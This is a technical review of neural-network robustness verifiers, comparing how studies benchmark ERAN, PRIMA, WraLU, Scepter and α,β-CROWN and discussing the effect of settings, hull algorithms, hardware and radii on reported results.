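DNNV is a program that gives 13 verifiers a common interface. Four of the 13 are ERAN analyses: DeepZ, DeepPoly, RefineZono and RefinePoly. DNNV first replaces operations that a verifier doesn't support with equivalent ones. For example, batch normalization in a trained network multiplies a value by a constant s and adds a constant t. If the layer before it computes wx + b, then

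s(wx + b) + t = (sw)x + (sb + t),

so DNNV can change the weights of that layer and delete the normalization.

DNNV can also rewrite the property. Suppose a clothing classifier should never score "sneaker" above "pullover" when it classifies an image as a coat. MIPVerify accepts only robustness properties, so DNNV adds layers that classify the network's output as a violation or not, then uses MIPVerify to prove that no output is classified as a violation. If a verifier reports a counterexample, DNNV checks it by running the network on it. Shriver and colleagues found that these conversions raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%.

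### Running, copying, reimplementing and borrowing

Papers that compare themselves with ERAN do one or more of the following:

- They run ERAN. In November 2026, Singh and colleagues timed its DeepPoly and DeepZ analyses on the same processors as their own program, Scepter.
- They copy published numbers. In 2021, Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with the times that ERAN's team had reported in the 2020 competition.
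- They write their own version of DeepPoly. Scepter is again an example, since it generates its DeepPoly program from a short specification instead of using ERAN's code.
- They borrow the networks and leave out the verifier. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, took 60 of his 79 test networks from ERAN but did not run ERAN, because he considered MN-BaB its successor.

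Researchers can control ERAN's hardware and time limits only by running it themselves, but they are then responsible for its settings. ERAN's solver calls stop after one second by default, while the SRI Lab recommends ten seconds for refining the neurons of fully connected networks. Refinement also has to be turned on with an extra option. In the PRIMA team's tests, joint bounds alone proved fewer than half as many images robust as the full method, so a new verifier could appear to beat PRIMA when it has only beaten PRIMA without refinement.

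Copying numbers from an earlier paper avoids the risk of running a baseline with bad settings, but those numbers reflect the older experiment's hardware and time limits. Researchers can also use published numbers to justify leaving a method out. Ma and colleagues did not run OptC2V in 2024 because PRIMA's published results were already better. This is a reasonable way to save work, but it assumes that the earlier ranking also holds on the new networks.

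A reimplementation can give very different results even if the mathematics is the same. CROWN and DeepPoly compute equivalent ReLU bounds, but on an MNIST network with 110 neurons, Ma and colleagues verified 3 of 100 images with CROWN and 44 with DeepPoly. They attribute most such differences to default settings. DeepPoly took the last ReLU layer into account and clipped every pixel's range to [0, 1], the range of real pixel values. A black pixel with a radius of 0.03 then ranges over [0, 0.03] instead of [−0.03, 0.03]. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, so clipping removes nearly half the range of most pixels. On the five CIFAR-10 networks, where few pixels are that close to 0 or 1, the two methods' counts differed by at most one image.

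### PRIMA against a newer hull algorithm

PRIMA is the natural baseline for researchers who want to compute joint constraints faster. Ma and colleagues replaced PRIMA's hull algorithm with their own, WraLU, and left the rest of the verifier unchanged. This is a good experimental design because any difference in the results should come from the hulls.

WraLU starts from the fact that the lower sides of a ReLU's hull are already known: the output is at least 0 and at least its input. To find the upper sides, it takes each inequality that describes the inputs and tilts it until it touches the hull. In the small network, the pair (a, b) lies in the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2, and one side of this diamond is

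2 + a + b ≥ 0.

WraLU first looks for the largest β such that 2 + a + b ≥ βp at every corner of the diamond. Only the corner (2, 0) has a positive p. There the left side is 4 and p is 2, so β = 2. WraLU then adds q in the same way, by looking for the largest β such that 2 + a + b − 2p ≥ βq. Only the corner (0, 2) has a positive q, and β is again 2. The result is

2 + a + b ≥ 2p + 2q,

which is the joint constraint p + q ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2 that kPoly and PRIMA compute. The other three sides of the diamond lead to the same inequality. (For some of them, WraLU has to tilt towards p − a or q − b instead of p or q.)

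This takes very little computation because WraLU only evaluates a few fractions at the corners of the input shape, but it can miss constraints. For a triangle of inputs with x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≥ −1 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, the exact hull has two inequalities that WraLU never finds because they contain a negative coefficient that its procedure rules out.

Ma and colleagues first tested the algorithms on randomly generated input shapes. For groups of three ReLUs, with 27 random inequalities on the inputs, they found:

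| Method | Volume relative to exact hull | Time per hull |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 1 | 381 ms |
| WraLU, both neuron orders | 1.5 | 0.53 ms |
| WraLU | 2.1 | 0.36 ms |
| PRIMA | 4.1 | 1.1 ms |
| Triangles | 15 | 0.04 ms |

PRIMA looks far less precise here than in the measurements by Müller and colleagues, whose approximate hulls were only about 5% larger than the exact ones. The input shapes probably explain much of the difference. PRIMA's algorithm accepts only octahedra, so the random shapes first had to be enclosed in octahedra, which added volume before the hull computation began. In an actual run of PRIMA, the inputs are already octahedra, so the random shapes exaggerate how much a verifier would gain from changing its hull algorithm.

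The verification results are much closer. The table gives the number of images proved out of 100, using groups of three neurons:

| Network | Neurons | ε | DeepPoly | PRIMA | PRIMA with WraLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST FCTiny (ERAN) | 110 | 0.03 | 44 | 56 | 58 |
| MNIST FCSmall (ERAN) | 510 | 0.019 | 53 | 60 | 60 |
| MNIST ConvBig (ERAN) | 48,064 | 0.305 | 49 | 55 | 51 |
| CIFAR-10 FCSmall (ERAN) | 610 | 0.0007 | 51 | 65 | 64 |
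| MNIST FCWide1 (new) | 2,058 | 0.025 | 50 | 67 | 74 |
| Fashion-MNIST FCWide1 (new) | 2,058 | 0.025 | 46 | 56 | 63 |
| MNIST ConvBig2 (new) | 48,064 | 0.025 | 43 | 48 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig2 (new) | 62,464 | 0.003 | 47 | 49 | 53 |

On the ten ERAN networks in the study, WraLU's standard version verified more images than PRIMA on one, fewer on three and the same number on six. On the 12 networks that the researchers added, it verified more on eight, fewer on one and the same number on three. It was usually faster on both sets. The conclusion about precision therefore depends heavily on which networks one counts. The added networks are also wider, though, and wider layers may benefit more from a better hull.

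Numerical failures affect some of these counts. With hundreds of thousands of constraints, rounding can make the linear program appear to have no solution, which a verifier could wrongly count as a proof. Ma and colleagues ran the solver more conservatively, repeated suspicious hull computations with exact fractions, and counted the remaining failures as unproved. This is safe, but a low count on the largest networks may be due to solver failures rather than an imprecise hull.

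The run times also suggest that PRIMA ran without its slow refinement of hidden neurons. Testing 100 images on FCSmall took 511 seconds, about 5 seconds per image, while the full PRIMA method took 159 seconds per image on a network of the same size. Leaving out refinement makes the effect of the hulls easier to see, but it also makes the PRIMA counts lower than the full method can achieve.

On FCTiny, the smallest network, allowing two groups to share two neurons instead of one raised the number of images PRIMA verified from 56 to 62, but also raised the total time from 112 to 824 seconds. With groups of five, which PRIMA's code doesn't support, WraLU verified 71 images in 7,067 seconds. The PRIMA paper had reported no benefit from more overlap or from groups of four on the 5 × 100 network. Larger groups may therefore be worthwhile on some networks, but they take so long that this is hard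 to test on networks much bigger than 110 neurons.

*WraAct* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) introduced the much faster hull method for sigmoid, tanh and max pooling mentioned earlier. On 100 benchmark samples, the method verified up to 20 more than PRIMA. It also handled residual networks of about 22,000 neurons in under a minute per image. *Support Triangle Machine* (2025) instead builds joint constraints from existing single-neuron approximations.

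The WraLU experiments include no branch-and-bound verifier. Ma and colleagues call PRIMA the state-of-the-art verifier for joint constraints, but MN-BaB had already combined PRIMA's constraints with branch and bound in 2022. The WraLU results are good evidence about hull algorithms, but they don't show how much a better hull would help today's leading verifiers.

### Scepter's speedup over ERAN

Scepter runs the same analysis as DeepPoly but organises the computation differently. During back-substitution, a verifier has to work out each neuron's dependence set, as GPUPoly does, and decide how to store the coefficients. Much of this depends only on the network's architecture, but existing programs repeat the work for every analysis. Scepter does it once for each architecture, then generates a program that consists almost entirely of arithmetic and can be reused for other weights, images and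 radii.

Singh and colleagues tested this on 44 networks, of which 42 also ran on a CPU. The table gives Scepter's average speedup for DeepPoly over the networks that both programs completed:

| Compared with | On a CPU | On a GPU |
|---|---|---|
| ERAN | 87.4× | – |
| GPUPoly | – | 6.57× |
| IVAN | 19.7× | 22.3× |
| Neuton | 5.58× | 30.7× |
| auto_LiRPA | 2.04× | 5.69× |

Neuton is an earlier program from the same group, IVAN is a verifier designed to reuse work between similar networks, and auto_LiRPA is the library that computes bounds for α,β-CROWN. For DeepZ, Scepter was 522 times faster than ERAN but only about four to five times faster than IVAN and Neuton.

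Scepter's 87.4-fold speedup over ERAN is correct, but it reflects ERAN's age more than Scepter's improvements. On the same processors, auto_LiRPA took only about twice as long as Scepter, so it must be roughly 40 times faster than ERAN, although the averages behind this estimate may cover different networks. Some of Scepter's advantage over ERAN probably also comes from omitting ERAN's slow protection against rounding errors.

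An average over many networks can also hide differences between small and large ones. Of the 44 networks, 28 have fewer than 10,000 neurons. On these small networks, Scepter was 8.5 times faster than auto_LiRPA on a GPU, but on those with 100,000 to 1 million neurons it was only 1.95 times faster. The overall speedup of 5.69 times therefore mostly reflects networks that were easy to analyse. Against GPUPoly, the speedup instead grew from 6 times on small networks to 9.3 times on large ones.

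Scepter's results on very large networks are more impressive. It completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. None of the GPU programs in the DeepPoly comparison completed either network. Singh and colleagues left both networks out of the CPU tests, so ERAN's own CPU version was not run on them. α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. However, the radii were 0.00004 and 0.000075, which are about a hundredth and a fiftieth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The experiment shows that DeepPoly can now run on networks of this size, but it hardly tests whether the bounds are still precise enough to be useful.

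A faster analysis can also prove more when a verifier uses it inside a search. Singh and colleagues ran the same input-splitting procedure with Scepter and with auto_LiRPA on 80 stability properties of a drone controller, allowing 25 seconds per property. Scepter proved all 80 and auto_LiRPA proved 12. The size of the gap depends on the time limit. Scepter needed up to 19 seconds per property and was about six times faster on the properties both proved, so auto_LiRPA would probably have proved most of the others within two minutes. On a second benchmark, with 100 seconds per query, Scepter solved 33 of 36 queries and auto_LiRPA solved 32.

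### König's comparison of eight verifiers

König argues that researchers often test a new verifier on a few networks created for that purpose, and against baselines chosen for unclear reasons. Different researchers can then each claim that their method is the best without anyone having compared the methods directly. He therefore ran eight complete verifiers on 41 MNIST and 38 CIFAR-10 networks from public repositories, with 100 images per network and a limit of one hour per query. The main results use ε = 0.012, about three brightness steps. The experiments took roughly 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

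He used default settings, as an ordinary user might, whereas competition teams adapt their tools to the benchmarks. The table gives the number of queries solved, counting both proofs and counterexamples:

| Verifier | Processor | MNIST, ReLU | CIFAR-10, ReLU | MNIST, tanh | MNIST, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 | 319 | 306 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 | 0 | 305 |
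| BaDNB (OVAL) | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 | – | – |
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 | 556 | 581 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 | – | – |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 | – | 0 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 | – | – |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 | – | – |
| Total queries | | 2,500 | 2,500 | 600 | 600 |

König concludes that the best verifiers complement one another and that none dominates. The three GPU tools together solved 2,308 of the MNIST ReLU queries, 61 more than α,β-CROWN alone. α,β-CROWN solved the most of the three, but the other two between them solved every query that it did. Running two CPU tools for half an hour each could also solve more queries than running one for an hour. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, Neurify and VeriNet solved 963 queries this way, compared with 915 for Neurify alone.

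The mix of proofs and counterexamples partly explains why the ranking changes between the two datasets. Of the ReLU queries that the GPU tools solved, 94% on MNIST ended in proofs, while 96% on CIFAR-10 ended in counterexamples, because a radius of 0.012 is large for those networks. BaDNB's lead on CIFAR-10 therefore comes mainly from finding counterexamples and is little evidence of how tight its bounds are. PRIMA's published tables count only proofs, so including a complete verifier's counterexamples in a comparison with PRIMA would make that verifier look better even if it were no better at proving robustness.

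Some scores depend more on software than on algorithms. Most of Neurify's failures on MNIST came from networks with three-dimensional inputs, and Neurify accepts only two or four dimensions. König ran the CPU tools through DNNV, which contained an older version of VeriNet than the one VeriNet's developers offered separately. He also selected tools from the 2021 and 2022 competitions, so the results, though published in October 2025, are a poor guide to the versions that competed in 2026.

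Comparing CPU and GPU tools by time per query favours the GPU tools, because a GPU tool uses the whole GPU for one query, while a 32-core processor can work on 32 queries at once if each needs only one core. GPU tools may not have this advantage if the measure is queries solved per hour or per dollar. König limited the CPU tools to one core and 3 GB of memory. Even with these limits, VeriNet solved far more of the MNIST tanh and sigmoid queries than either GPU tool.

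These results also weaken the case for leaving out ERAN. MN-BaB may have replaced ERAN for ReLU networks, but MN-BaB solved none of the 1,200 tanh queries on the two datasets. PRIMA had proved robustness on tanh networks in 2021, but at smaller radii, so it is unclear whether ERAN would have done better here. Testing ERAN on the same queries would have been useful.

### Beating DeepPoly, PRIMA or α,β-CROWN

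Proving more properties than DeepPoly is a modest achievement in 2026. DeepPoly makes a single pass and usually finishes in seconds, so a method that takes minutes should prove more. Researchers also often choose radii at which DeepPoly proves robustness for about half of the images, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. A comparison with DeepPoly is most useful for showing which queries simple bounds can already settle and which need something better. Computing DeepPoly's bounds faster, by contrast, could benefit the many current verifiers that use bounds of this type, provided that the new program is also faster than auto_LiRPA or GPUPoly and not only ERAN's CPU code.

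Outperforming PRIMA is good evidence for a new way of computing joint constraints if everything else stays the same, as in the WraLU experiments. It doesn't show that the whole verifier is competitive, because branch and bound can make up for looser constraints with more splits. To test whether it is, researchers would have to add the new constraints to a tool such as MN-BaB and measure how many more properties it proves in the same time. For sigmoid and tanh, a comparison with VeriNet would also be worthwhile, because VeriNet did well in König's tests.

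α,β-CROWN is the hardest of the three to beat, and proving more properties than a well-configured current version, on comparable hardware and with the same time limit, would be strong evidence that a verifier is among the best for that type of network. The configuration matters because α,β-CROWN's competition results come from settings that its developers adapted to each benchmark, and a user who runs the defaults may get a much weaker opponent. Proofs and counterexamples should be counted separately, and the radius should be large enough to matter in practice. BaDNB solved 504 more CIFAR-10 ReLU queries than α,β-CROWN in König's study, but all three GPU tools together produced only 102 proofs on those networks.
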